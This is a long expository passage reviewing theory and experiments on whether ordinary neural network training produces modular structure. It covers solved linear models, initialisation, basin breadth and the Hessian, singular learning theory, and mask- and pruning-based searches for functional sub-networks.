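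They solved the whole course of α for a linear network whose output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. Let ν be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour divided by the strength of shape alone, measured once in the inputs and once in the target outputs. At the end of training

α = (1 − √(νᵢνₒ)) / (1 + √(νᵢνₒ)),

where i stands for inputs and o for outputs. If both ratios are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. If either is zero, as when the network has to report shape and colour separately, α ends at 1.

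The formula fits the contrast between sums and products in the previous section. If the target is only the product of the two factors, νₒ is infinite and α approaches −1 for any inputs that contain some interaction, so the direction for shape reverses when the colour changes. The digit sum doesn't quite meet the paper's conditions, because both digits affect the same single output.

More layers brought α closer to 1, and the size of the starting weights determined how high it rose during training. Yang and colleagues also extended the theory to very wide nonlinear networks, where ReLU units made α depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. A consistent direction makes it easier to read a factor out of the network, but that direction can involve every hidden unit, so a network can have a high α without having separate parts.

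### Starting weights

In a linear network, the difference between the squared weights leading out of a hidden unit and those leading into it stays constant during training. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, used this fact to explain when one unit takes over a task. They considered two hidden units that could each learn the same input-output pattern of strength s. If λ is a unit's constant difference, its speed of learning depends on

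√(4s² + λ²).

For s = 1, this is 2 when the weights are balanced and about 3.6 when λ is 3. A unit with a large imbalance can therefore finish learning before a balanced one has begun, and the balanced one stays nearly inactive. The analysis covers only imbalances in which the output weights are larger, because larger input weights tend to leave the hidden features almost unchanged during training.

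They then trained nonlinear networks with two hidden units to imitate a network with one. The strongest influence on specialisation was the asymmetry of the readout weights, which connect the hidden units to the output. A unit that started with most of the readout weight usually did the whole task, while units that started with equal weights tended to share it. The overall size of the weights also had an effect. Earlier work had concluded that networks with sigmoidal units, whose output levels off at both ends, specialise and that ReLU networks don't. Jarvis and colleagues produced the opposite result by choosing different starting weights.

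Specialisation here means that one unit performs a single task while the other stays idle, not that two units divide two sub-calculations between them. It can still make a unit easier to protect from changes during later training. When the researchers trained a second task with a penalty on changing weights that mattered for the first, a specialised network could keep its working unit fixed and learn the second task with the idle one. In an unspecialised network, both units mattered equally for the first task, so the penalty either blocked new learning or failed to prevent forgetting.

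An experiment with several factors gave some support to a broader reading. The researchers trained networks to compress and reconstruct images of coloured shapes. When the encoder's early layers started with smaller weights and its readout with larger ones, the internal variables separated the factors of the images better, and the reconstructions stayed about as good. The starting weights didn't produce this separation alone, because the training loss included a term that other researchers have used to encourage it. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

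### Later layers that repair earlier ones

All of this might suggest that a part is safest if the rest of the network can't alter it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, proved that in some networks the reverse is true. Their example is the target

x1⁴ + 2x2⁴ + 0.1(x1⁴ + 2x2⁴ + x3²)².

Suppose the target combines the simple expression x1⁴ + 2x2⁴ with a more complicated term. A network could learn the simple expression in a lower layer and reuse it in a higher one. But training the lower layer alone fits it to the whole target, including the complicated term, which it can't represent. Its best fit might be (x1² + √0.1 x3²)² + 2x2⁴, which wrongly includes x3. If training then freezes the lower layer, every later layer has to use the faulty feature. Training the layers together corrects the feature, because the higher layer gradually accounts for the complicated term and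 the remaining error no longer pushes x3 into the lower layer.

The theorem limits the squared error in a lower layer's features to roughly a constant times the squared contribution of the first layer the network hasn't yet learned. If successive layers contribute to the answer with weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01, learning the second layer reduces the bound for the first from about 0.01 to about 0.0001. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the first layer of an image network alone for 80 passes through the data, until its features stopped improving. The features improved again when the other layers were trained with it.

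The proof needs many assumptions:

- The units square their inputs, and some connections skip layers.
- The target is itself a network of the same kind, with well-behaved weights, and its layers become narrower with depth.
- Each layer contributes much less to the answer than the layer before it.
- The inputs follow a Gaussian or similar distribution.
- The depth may grow with the number of inputs d, but only more slowly than log log d.
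- The training method is a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, with extra penalties on the weights.

Under these conditions the network recovers each layer's features only up to a rotation, so several features may still be mixed across the units of one layer. The theorem therefore applies to sequential steps and gives no reason to expect parallel parts, such as two digit readers, to separate. As in the earlier derivation, the lower layer went wrong because it was compensating for the rest of the network, and it recovered once the rest improved. This is evidence against freezing a part early in training, as cascade-correlation does.

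### Less data but the same training loss

Modular networks may do much better than ordinary ones on examples they haven't seen. Boopathy and colleagues modelled a network as a linear function of its parameters and found that the number of training examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. When the task is a sum of modules that each depend on only a few directions in the input, a network with the same modular structure needs a number of examples that doesn't grow with the input's dimension.

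This advantage may have no effect on the training loss. For n examples, p parameters and a single output, the model gives an expected training loss of

[(n − min(n, p)) / n] × c(p + 1)^(−Ω^(−m)),

where c and Ω are constants and m is the dimension of the input. For the modular network, the dimension b that each module receives replaces m. If there are at least as many parameters as examples, the first factor is zero and both networks fit the training data perfectly, so the loss exerts no pull towards the modular one, however much better it does on new data.

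With fewer parameters than examples, the ordinary and modular networks have different training losses. For 200 examples, 99 parameters, c = 1, Ω = 2, m = 10 and b = 1, the loss is about 0.50 for the ordinary network and about 0.05 for the modular one. Training that rarely repeats an example may be closer to this case, so whether training favours modularity depends on the amount of data as well as on the task.

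In the experiments, networks built with a modular layout but given random starting weights did worse than ordinary ones on a task made of sine waves, because gradient descent often failed to align the modules with the right directions in the input. Boopathy and colleagues improved the results by choosing those directions before normal training began. For each candidate set of directions, they calculated the smallest weights that would fit the training data, then adjusted the directions to shrink those weights. The chosen directions were close to the true ones, although the networks still needed more data as the dimension grew. Every set of directions can fit the training data in this calculation, so the right one has to be identified by the size of the weights rather than by the loss. A training method that favours small weights might therefore favour modular solutions even where the loss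 doesn't.

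## Arguments from the number and breadth of solutions

If many settings of the weights give the same training loss, whether training reaches a modular or a mixed solution may depend on how much of the space of possible weight settings each kind takes up. Mixed solutions seem to be far more numerous than modular ones. But the region of low loss around a modular solution may be broader, which could make the solution easier to reach or harder to leave.

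### Mixing that the next layer undoes

Suppose a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has to output its inputs unchanged. In the tidy solution, each hidden unit carries one input. We can also rotate the hidden layer by any angle θ:

h1 = x1 cos θ − x2 sin θ  and  h2 = x1 sin θ + x2 cos θ.

The output layer then recovers x1 as h1 cos θ + h2 sin θ, and x2 as h2 cos θ − h1 sin θ. At 30 degrees, h1 is 0.87x1 − 0.5x2. The network's outputs are still exact, but each hidden unit now contributes to both of them. Each unit carries a single input only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and a randomly chosen angle has about a 2% chance of being within one degree of such a multiple.

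Modular solutions are much less likely in wider layers. A rotation of ten hidden units has 45 independent angles. To keep two groups of five units separate, 25 of those angles have to be zero, while the other 20 only mix units within a group. Exactly modular solutions therefore take up no volume among the rotated solutions, and nearly modular ones take up very little.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) explains that a linear network can mix its hidden units in any invertible way, not just by rotation, and undo the mixing in the next layer. It also proves that the solutions with the smallest total squared weights differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. So a training method that favours small weights still doesn't favour the modular solution in a linear network.

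Most of this freedom disappears in a ReLU network, because the next layer usually can't undo a rotation once the units have set negative values to zero. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception, in which units that switch on and off for exactly the same examples can still mix freely. Units in two separate digit readers would rarely switch together because they respond to different images, so the exception would mostly allow mixing within one reader. The linear example therefore overstates how freely ordinary networks can mix, although they have other ways to do it, such as the small votes for different sums described at the start.

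Work on evolution offers some indirect support for the counting argument. McKay (2018) found that in one standard test problem, modular solutions were relatively rare even when they did emerge. Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits, quoted in the forum post *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, says there are typically "many possible connections that break modularity and increase fitness". If so, an initially modular system would soon lose its modularity. A network that already has zero training loss can't lose modularity in this way, because no extra connection can lower its loss.

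### Breadth and the Hessian

At a minimum of the loss, all the slopes are zero, so the effect of a small change in the weights depends on curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for each pair of weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. Moving the weights a small distance r along an eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λr².

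If we allow the loss to rise by 0.01, the weights can move 0.1 in a direction where the eigenvalue λ is 2, but 10 in a direction where λ is 0.0002. The volume of the low-loss region is roughly proportional to the product of these distances, so a few near-zero eigenvalues can make the region many times larger. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the loss is flat in that direction, at least to second order.

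In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) worked out where the Hessian's small eigenvalues come from in a network with zero training error. They defined a weight's feature as how much the output changes on each training example when that weight moves. With a squared-error loss, each entry of the Hessian is the average product of two features over the training examples.

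For example, suppose the output is w1x + w2x, the average of x² is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. Both weights multiply the same feature, so the Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue arises because raising w1 and lowering w2 by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. If w2 instead multiplies an unrelated input of the same size, both eigenvalues are 1, and any change to the weights changes the output. A solution with fewer or smaller independent features is therefore broader.

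This extends *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a post in which Vivek Hebbar linked flat directions to overlap between the output's gradients on different examples. Hebbar later wrote that his post had not held up well. A critic on the same forum objected that such calculations hold for almost any smooth function, not just neural networks. The critic also noted that training sets often contain more examples than the network has weights, in which case exactly flat directions are not guaranteed.

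The calculation does not involve modules. The 2022 team conjectured a link to modularity, reasoning that a module passes on only a short summary of what it has computed, so a modular network discards more information and should have fewer independent features. An earlier version of the argument was that one can rearrange the inside of a module in many ways without changing its output. A commenter replied that the same is true of a whole network treated as one module. Splitting the network in two might even reduce this freedom, because each half then has to produce a particular output.

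Sharing can also reduce the number of features a network needs, for example when one stroke detector serves both digit readers instead of each having its own, so breadth could favour the shared version. The team reported that its early experiments on simple networks seemed to support the idea that modular solutions are broader, but it asked others to replicate the experiments.

### When free directions interact

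The Hessian can't distinguish all kinds of flatness. A comment under *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives the example of a single weight w with loss w²ᵏ. For every k above 1, the second derivative at the minimum is zero, but the low-loss region gets broader as k increases. If we allow a loss of up to 0.0001, w can reach 0.01 when the loss is w², and 0.1 when it is w⁴.

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures the breadth of a solution with the learning coefficient. If the volume of weight space with loss below ε shrinks roughly like εᶜ as ε falls, c is the learning coefficient. A weight with an ordinary quadratic effect on the loss adds ½ to c, and a weight with no effect adds nothing, so twice the learning coefficient can be used to count the weights that affect the loss.

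Bushnaq and colleagues' argument for modularity concerns whether free directions remain free when the weights move along several of them at once. Their example is the loss w1²w2² near the point where both weights are zero. Changing either weight alone from that point leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it, so the points of zero loss form a cross. If each weight can range from −1 to 1, the loss is below 0.0001 in about 6% of the square, compared with all of it if neither weight affected the loss. In terms of the learning coefficient, the two apparently free directions count as only one.

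Suppose the weights belong to two modules that receive different inputs, produce different outputs and have no connections between them. A harmless change in one module can't make a change in the other harmful, so the network has as many free directions as the two modules combined. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, separate modules give a network more free directions.

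If one module sends a number to the other, only changes that leave that number alone are guaranteed to stay harmless. Every such number is a further constraint. To estimate the effect of a connection's strength, Bushnaq and colleagues assumed that the constraints are independent and that each would remove the same amount of freedom at full strength. A connection of weight w then removes a fraction

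1 − 2 log w / log ε

of that amount, where ε is the rise in loss that we ignore. With ε at 0.0001, a weight of 1 removes all of it, a weight of 0.1 removes half and a weight of 0.01 removes none. Two connections of 0.1 therefore cost as much freedom as one of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest looking for modules by finding the division of a network that minimises this cost, which would weigh connections quite differently from Q.

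The derivation showing that free directions add applies only to networks whose cross-connections stay fixed. The researchers who made it didn't calculate what happens when those connections can change. They acknowledge that on most real tasks the solutions with the most freedom might be mixed, though they say they know of no compelling reason to expect this. The claim that training favours modular networks is therefore still a conjecture.

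The two-unit linear network shows why the missing step matters. It has eight weights and, by our calculation, four free directions at every solution. If the four cross-connections are held at zero, only two of those directions remain, and they rescale the units. The other two lead from the tidy solution to mixed ones. A pure rotation leaves every eigenvalue of the Hessian unchanged, so the tidy solution in this network is exactly as broad as its rotated versions.

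### Why breadth might matter to training

A network that starts from random weights is more likely to reach a broad region than a narrow one. A broad region may also be harder to leave. Training on small batches adds random noise to the weight updates, and a random change of a given size raises the loss less where the curvature is lower. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes the flat minima hypothesis, which holds that this noise steers training towards flatter regions.

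Step size has a similar effect even without noise. If the loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, a step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, which brings w closer to zero only if λ is below 2/η. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so at a curvature of 25 each step multiplies w by −1.5 and moves it further from zero. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) defines stable solutions by applying this limit to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The limit restricts only the sharpest direction, so a modular solution with many flat directions and one very sharp one could still be unstable.

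Singular learning theory makes a more precise prediction for an idealised learner that updates probabilities over all weight settings by Bayes' rule. With n examples, the probability of a region with the lowest possible loss shrinks roughly like n⁻ᶜ, where c is the region's learning coefficient. If a modular solution's coefficient is lower than a non-modular solution's by 1, the modular solution is about 10,000 times more probable after 10,000 examples, other things being equal. Gradient descent isn't a Bayesian learner, though, and, as in the solved models, the starting weights and the speed of learning can decide the outcome before breadth has much effect.

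There is also evidence that flatter solutions aren't always better. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders, unrelated to modular networks). A method designed to seek flat regions found by far the flattest solutions, but none of those networks learned to handle new examples. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, 99% of runs learned to do so, even though their solutions were much sharper. The experiment didn't measure modularity, but it gives a reason not to assume that flatness selects the kind of solution a person would prefer.

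### Rescaling the weights

Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that rescaling weights can change the breadth of a solution without changing what the network computes. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output the same. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar say in *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) that this makes it vacuous to claim in general that flat solutions perform well on new data.

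The loss (w1w2 − 1)², the simplest example in *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025), shows why the breadth of solutions is hard to compare. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 solves the task. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and 4 at w1 = w2 = 1, and 0 and about 200 at w1 = 10 and w2 = 0.1. The second solution is about 50 times sharper by this measure, although the two networks behave identically. The area with loss below any small cutoff is also infinite, because the low-loss strip continues forever as one weight grows and the other shrinks. Comparing the volumes of modular and mixed solutions therefore requires a limit on the weights or a rule for how likely each starting point is.

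The objection is more damaging to arguments that rely on the size of the eigenvalues than to Bushnaq and colleagues' argument from free directions, since both solutions have exactly one zero eigenvalue. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the number of free directions doesn't change under invertible linear changes of coordinates. Vardhan and colleagues also found that, for one class of two-layer networks, the flattest solutions do have a connection with performance on new data.

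### More weights and more interactions

Bushnaq conjectured that an optimiser drops interactions between weights when there are too many to tune. A network with 100 weights has 4,950 pairs that might interact, and one with a million has about 500 billion. The conjecture therefore predicts little modularity in networks with 10 to 100 weights and more in larger ones, even if the task stays the same. He thought this matched what people had observed in small networks, large networks and biology.

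The counting argument suggests that modular solutions are less likely, at least for linear layers. If n hidden units are split into two equal groups, n²/4 angles have to be zero to keep the groups separate, so modular solutions get rarer as the layer widens. The tuning argument, like Simon's search count, assumes that interactions are adjusted one at a time, which isn't how gradient descent works. Extra weights can also make good solutions easier to reach.

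The evidence that large networks are modular was uncertain. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reported that networks trained with pruning, which removes the smallest weights, were often more modular than about 99.7% of comparable random networks. But according to the 2022 team, Daniel Filian, a researcher involved in this work, said that a rerun with a different measure found no more modularity than chance would produce.

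Bushnaq called his conjecture "dead easy to test", and the team proposed training networks of different sizes on the same task and comparing each with random networks of the same size. No one seems to have published such an experiment. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) comes close, with modules of 6, 12, 25 and 50 units, and found the same pattern of benefits at every size. But its networks had modules built in, so the result doesn't show whether larger networks form modules by themselves.

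### Noise at every scale

Another commenter in 2022 proposed that noise inside a network favours modular solutions. If modular solutions are broader, noise should harm them less. The same should hold within each module, so noise throughout the network would favour modularity at every scale. If this is right, networks trained with internal noise will be more modular than the same networks trained without it, and their modules will contain smaller modules. Noise in the input alone may not have this effect.

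The commenter didn't know how strong the effect would be and suspected that noise might harm modular solutions less without making them easier to train. He also thought noise resembled a penalty on connections. If a unit adds signals from 100 others, each with independent noise of size 1, the total noise has size 10, compared with 2 for four signals, so noise favours units with few inputs. But if the 100 units all carry the same signal, averaging them reduces the noise to 0.1, which favours spreading a calculation over many units.

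Whether noise favours a modular solution also depends on the kind of noise. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights restricts a linear network's hidden representations, while robustness to noise in the input does not. The restriction fixes how similar the hidden activity is for different inputs, but a rotation preserves those similarities, so the restriction doesn't favour a modular solution over a rotated one. Independent noise of equal size in every hidden unit doesn't either, because rotating such noise leaves it statistically the same. Noise that grows with a unit's activity can favour one over the other, and *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports modular wiring from a training penalty based on such noise.

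## Small networks trained on decomposable tasks with nothing added

Researchers can test whether ordinary training makes a network modular by training one on a task with known sub-calculations, adding nothing to encourage modularity, and looking for parts that match those sub-calculations.

Experiments in the 1980s and 1990s usually used a what-and-where task, in which the network received a small pattern somewhere on a grid and had to identify the pattern and its location. Bullinaria, who worked on such tasks, stated that modularity does not arise spontaneously under standard gradient descent. Results from more recent experiments vary more, partly because researchers look for parts in different ways.

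### Training a mask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, defined parts by function and searched for them with weight masks. They trained a network on the whole task, then froze its weights and gave each one an on/off switch with an initial 0.9 probability of being on. Using examples of one sub-calculation, they repeatedly sampled several on/off patterns, ran the network with them and adjusted the probabilities to reduce the error. A penalty pushed every switch towards off, so a weight tended to stay on only if the sub-calculation depended on it. At the end they kept the weights whose probability was above one half. They used on/off switches because a mask that could rescale weights might build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

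If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps irrelevant weights, and two sub-calculations appear to share more weights than they do. If it is too strong, the mask loses weights that the sub-calculation needs. Csordás and colleagues set the penalty by training a mask on the full task, raising the penalty until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly. When they repeated the search on the same image network, the masks overlapped by about 93%.

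Even a stable search could assemble a circuit that the intact network doesn't use. To check for this, the researchers masked only about half of a network's weights, in either the early or the late layers. If the masked layers still worked with the untouched ones, they were probably performing their original function. Accuracy fell only a little in every case except one, a very large network with its early layers masked.

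A mask allows two tests. In the first, the researcher keeps only the weights in the addition mask and checks that the network can add but not multiply. In the second, the researcher removes those weights and checks that the network can multiply but not add. The second test is stricter because a network could pass the first even if multiplication used all the addition weights, as long as it also needed others.

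### The same sum learned twice

Csordás and colleagues distinguished two properties of a modular network: specialisation, which means using different weights for very different functions, and reuse, which means using the same weights whenever it performs the same function. They treated both as matters of degree and judged them mainly by how accuracy changes under different masks.

A network can specialise without reusing anything. In the digit task, a network with a separate reader for each image would be specialised, but it would have to learn the ten shapes twice. A single reader that handled both images would train on twice as many digits as either separate reader.

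Csordás and colleagues also measured overlap directly, dividing the number of shared weights either by the number in the two masks combined or by the number in the smaller mask. If addition uses 100 weights and multiplication uses the same 100 plus 280 others, the first measure is 0.26 and the second is 1. The ratio in this example comes from their experiments, where multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Because the two measures can differ this much, Csordás and colleagues relied on accuracy where they could.

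To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result. An extra input specified the operation, and both operations used the same inputs and outputs, which encouraged sharing. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. An ordinary feedforward network can't use the same weights for both sums in one pass, so they ran it once for each pair of numbers. They also used an LSTM, a network that works over several time steps and could perform the sums one after the other.

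The table gives the accuracy that remained after they removed the weights in one mask. All the networks had scored about 100% before.

| Task and network | Weights removed | Accuracy on addition, or on a + b | Accuracy on multiplication, or on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply, feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Add or multiply, feedforward | Multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| Add or multiply, LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
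| Add or multiply, LSTM | Multiplication | 1% | 2% |
| Two sums, feedforward | a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Two sums, feedforward | c + d | 92% | 21% |
| Two sums, LSTM | a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Two sums, LSTM | c + d | 99% | 2% |

Csordás and colleagues concluded that typical networks develop specialised parts but do not reuse them. Their evidence for specialisation is weaker than their evidence against reuse. Addition and multiplication shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, and each mask worked only for its own operation. But removing the multiplication weights ruined addition, and in the LSTM removing either set ruined both operations. The LSTM's two operations are therefore not functionally modular by the definition used here. Csordás and colleagues accept that the separation may be too weak to prevent interference.

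The networks' failure to reuse weights is clearer, since they learned the same operation twice in almost independent sets of weights. To check that the masks could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues replaced the input and output weights for one sum with those for the other, so that the hidden layers received identical signals for both sums. The hidden-layer masks then overlapped almost completely.

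There may have been more than two adders. When Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's hidden weights but left all the input and output weights in place, the networks still scored around 90% on both sums. They suggest that the hidden layers contain several sub-networks that can each do the addition. A mask may therefore find only one of many sufficient sets of weights.

This seems to contradict the neural race theory, in which shared pathways come to dominate because they learn from more examples. But Saxe and colleagues set the gates in that theory by hand, so the network didn't have to learn to route data to the shared section. In an ordinary network, the weights would have to bring c and d to the adder in the same encoding as a and b, then send the result to a different output. Csordás and colleagues propose that this routing is hard to learn because the same weights also have to transform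 the data.

Recurrent networks do reuse calculations in some settings. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* examined networks trained on many cognitive tasks that share steps such as memory and categorisation. The networks developed a characteristic pattern of activity for each step and often reused it across tasks. These tasks deliver information through the same inputs, so they may need less routing than the two sums. That would fit Csordás and colleagues' observation that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

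### Weights for particular combinations

If a network doesn't reuse calculations, it may also lack general rules. Csordás and colleagues looked for such rules with SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into a sequence of moves. They first trained an LSTM and a transformer, the type of network used for most language models, on commands of every kind. Then they trained masks on restricted sets of commands. In one set, "jump" appeared only by itself, while other actions appeared in combinations.

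After masking, accuracy fell sharply on the combinations missing from the restricted set, although a network with a general rule for "twice" should still have been able to apply it to "jump". The LSTM's mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move. The networks had used some of their weights only for particular combinations. The same happened when Csordás and colleagues trained masks on easy mathematics problems and tested them on harder ones that follow the same rules.

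The SCAN test is demanding, though, because the penalty removes any weight that the restricted set doesn't need. A network could have a general rule for "twice" and still lose a few links that connect the rule to "jump". The results show that the rule and the action weren't cleanly separate, but not that the network had no rule.

In an image experiment, they trained networks to sort photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplanes, birds and ships, and then trained masks with one class missing. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in a much deeper one. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the small network tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often have a similar blue background. The weights specific to each class are parts of a kind, but recognising ships isn't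 a step towards recognising birds, so the experiment is better evidence of how networks separate categories than of how they separate sub-calculations.

### A single combined answer

The arithmetic tasks also avoid Bushnaq's objection. Each example of the first task requires only one operation, and the two sums in the second have separate outputs. In both tasks, a mistake in one sub-calculation therefore doesn't affect the loss on the other.

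Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained networks on tasks with a single combined answer. In one task, the network sees four images of two shapes each. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network has to pick out the fourth, which breaks this rule. The training signal doesn't indicate whether that image broke the "inside" or the "contact" condition.

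After training, Lepori and colleagues froze the weights and used a mask to find the smallest set of them that could solve a version of the task in which only "inside" matters. They then tested the masked network, which keeps only those weights, on two sets of problems. In the first set, the shapes in the odd image touched but neither was inside the other. In the second, one shape was inside the other but didn't touch it. If the network has an "inside" part, the masked network should do better on the first set, and the original network without those weights should do better on the second. If the network had learned only a template for the whole rule, each would do equally well on both sets.

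They applied this test to rules that each combined two of three conditions: contact, inside and the number of shapes. For these image tasks, they trained two convolutional architectures and one transformer, each from three random seeds. They also tested the language model BERT-Small on sentences in which a verb or a word such as "themselves" has to agree with an earlier noun. All the trained models were more than 99% accurate on the full tasks.

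Many models contained sub-networks that did one sub-calculation and that Lepori and colleagues could remove without destroying the other sub-calculation, though most models did not divide the task perfectly. This is the best evidence from these experiments that a final-answer loss can produce functional parts. The removal test is especially informative because they did not train the remaining weights to do anything new, so the success of those weights at the other condition must come from the original network. The masked network's success may partly reflect the training of the mask, which used labels for a single condition.

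The way the conditions combine probably helped. An "inside" detector finds the odd image whenever that image breaks the "inside" condition, even if the network can't yet detect contact, so each part can reduce the loss on its own. The result may not extend to tasks like the earlier one with two arrows, where knowing the direction of one arrow doesn't help the network tell whether the two agree.

Lepori and colleagues also found that pretraining made the language models' structure more consistent. Pretraining on a large amount of unlabelled text may already have taught a model to tell singular from plural separately for nouns and for verbs, so the parts could have formed before it was trained on the task. Models trained from scratch are a cleaner test of what training on the task produces.

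### What pruning exposes

A network's wiring can look mixed even when its task splits into completely separate parts. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, trained networks with four binary inputs and four outputs. Two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two only on the remaining inputs. For each pair of input and output, they multiplied the sizes of the weights along every path between them and added up the products. In a modular network, this total should be much smaller for pairs where the output doesn't depend on the input.

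The nine networks tested had one to three hidden layers of 24, 36 or 48 units, and all of them learned the task perfectly. Only those with one hidden layer had significantly weaker paths between unrelated inputs and outputs.

This doesn't establish that the deeper networks mixed the two calculations. The measure ignores signs, so it counts even paths that cancel each other out. With 24 units per layer, the number of paths from each input to each output also grows from 24 with one hidden layer to 576 with two and 13,824 with three. Small, useless weights left over from the random initialization could therefore hide a separation that ablation would detect.

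A second task tested whether networks would reuse intermediate values. All the information from four inputs could pass through three intermediate values and then two, which sixteen outputs would share. A network with hidden layers of three and two units could learn the task, but wider networks spread the path strength over nearly all their units because nothing in training favored using fewer.

Patil and colleagues then pruned the networks. They removed a share of the smallest weights, retrained the network, and repeated this until it could no longer match its original accuracy. They then returned to the last successful version and removed weights in smaller steps. Pruning separated the unrelated inputs and outputs at every depth. On the reuse task, it usually reduced the second hidden layer to the expected two units but failed to reduce the first to the expected three. Patil and colleagues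 suspect that early pruning removed some connections from every unit, leaving none with enough to compute a shared value.

The method worked on both tasks when they pruned whole units first. They scored each unit by estimating how much the loss would change if its output were zero, removed the lowest-scoring units, and then pruned the remaining connections. By grouping units that fed the same later units, they could recover the structure of a wide range of Boolean tasks and of two tasks built from MNIST digits.

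Pruning of this kind exposes the structure of the task, which was the aim of the paper, but it is poor evidence that the network had that structure before pruning. The network retrains after every cut, so its calculations can move to different weights. And if two halves of a task have nothing in common, the sparsest network that solves it needs no connections between them, even if the original network mixed them. A mask trained on frozen weights avoids the first problem because the weights can't adapt. To find out whether Patil and colleagues' deeper networks already had separate calculations, researchers would have to apply such masks before pruning.

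### Two halves with adjustable links

If ordinary training doesn't separate the wiring, a designer could separate most of it and leave the rest to training. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two densely connected groups of 25 units and varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that were present. In the basic version, each group received one MNIST digit. The network had to report one of the digits if the two had the same parity and the other if they didn't.

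This task divides almost perfectly because each group can recognise its own digit and only needs to send the other group one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

To measure specialisation, Béna and Goodman froze each trained network and trained a separate network, called a probe, to identify each digit from one group's activity. Suppose a probe identifies the group's own digit every time and the other digit 55% of the time, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, these results become 1 and 0.5. The group's specialisation is the difference, 0.5. If the other group has the opposite preference to the same degree, the whole network also scores 0.5.

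The groups specialised strongly only when there were very few connections between them. At a Q of 0.4, which is normally considered very modular, specialisation was still weak. For two equal groups,

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p),

so a Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 0.11, or about 69 connections in each direction. That is a lot of wiring for one bit. With only one connection in each direction, Q rises to just 0.498. Nearly all the change in function therefore takes place within a narrow range of Q, and the measure gives little warning of it.

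Béna and Goodman obtained similar results with two other measures: how much accuracy fell when they hid a group's activity from a newly trained readout, and how closely a group's activity followed each digit. But all three measures mainly detect where information about the digits is, rather than which information the original network uses to produce its answer. For example, one group could receive the identity of the other digit but use only whether it was odd, which would make the network appear less specialised than its calculations are.

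The timing supports this reading. When many connections linked the groups, specialisation fell as soon as the groups began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy images, where each moment brought some new information, specialisation kept falling. A group can start by processing only its own digit and later hold information about both, so a single score may depend on when the researcher measures it.

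Specialisation also depended on the data. It disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because recognising one then usually identified the other. It was stronger when each group received letters from a different set. When both groups received both images, they specialised much less, and mostly when they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone.

### Many tasks and few units

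That last result suggests that scarcity can force a division of labour. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that brains save energy by using few neurons at a time, but artificial networks don't face this pressure. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks that required memory, decisions, categorisation or self-control. The units could develop into clusters that specialised in different cognitive processes. *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks* reports that a penalty on long connections can also group the units in each cluster close together in space.

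Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained networks of different sizes on varying numbers of the same 20 tasks. With 64 or 32 units, the networks learned well and Q had no clear relationship to the number of tasks. With 25 or 16 units, the networks learned less well and Q rose with the number of tasks. Networks that gained connections gradually during training became more modular than networks that had the same number from the start.

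The preprint *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* similarly reports that networks that learned several tasks were more modular than networks that learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Networks given the tasks one after another were the most modular, and they also lost less performance when connections were selectively pruned.

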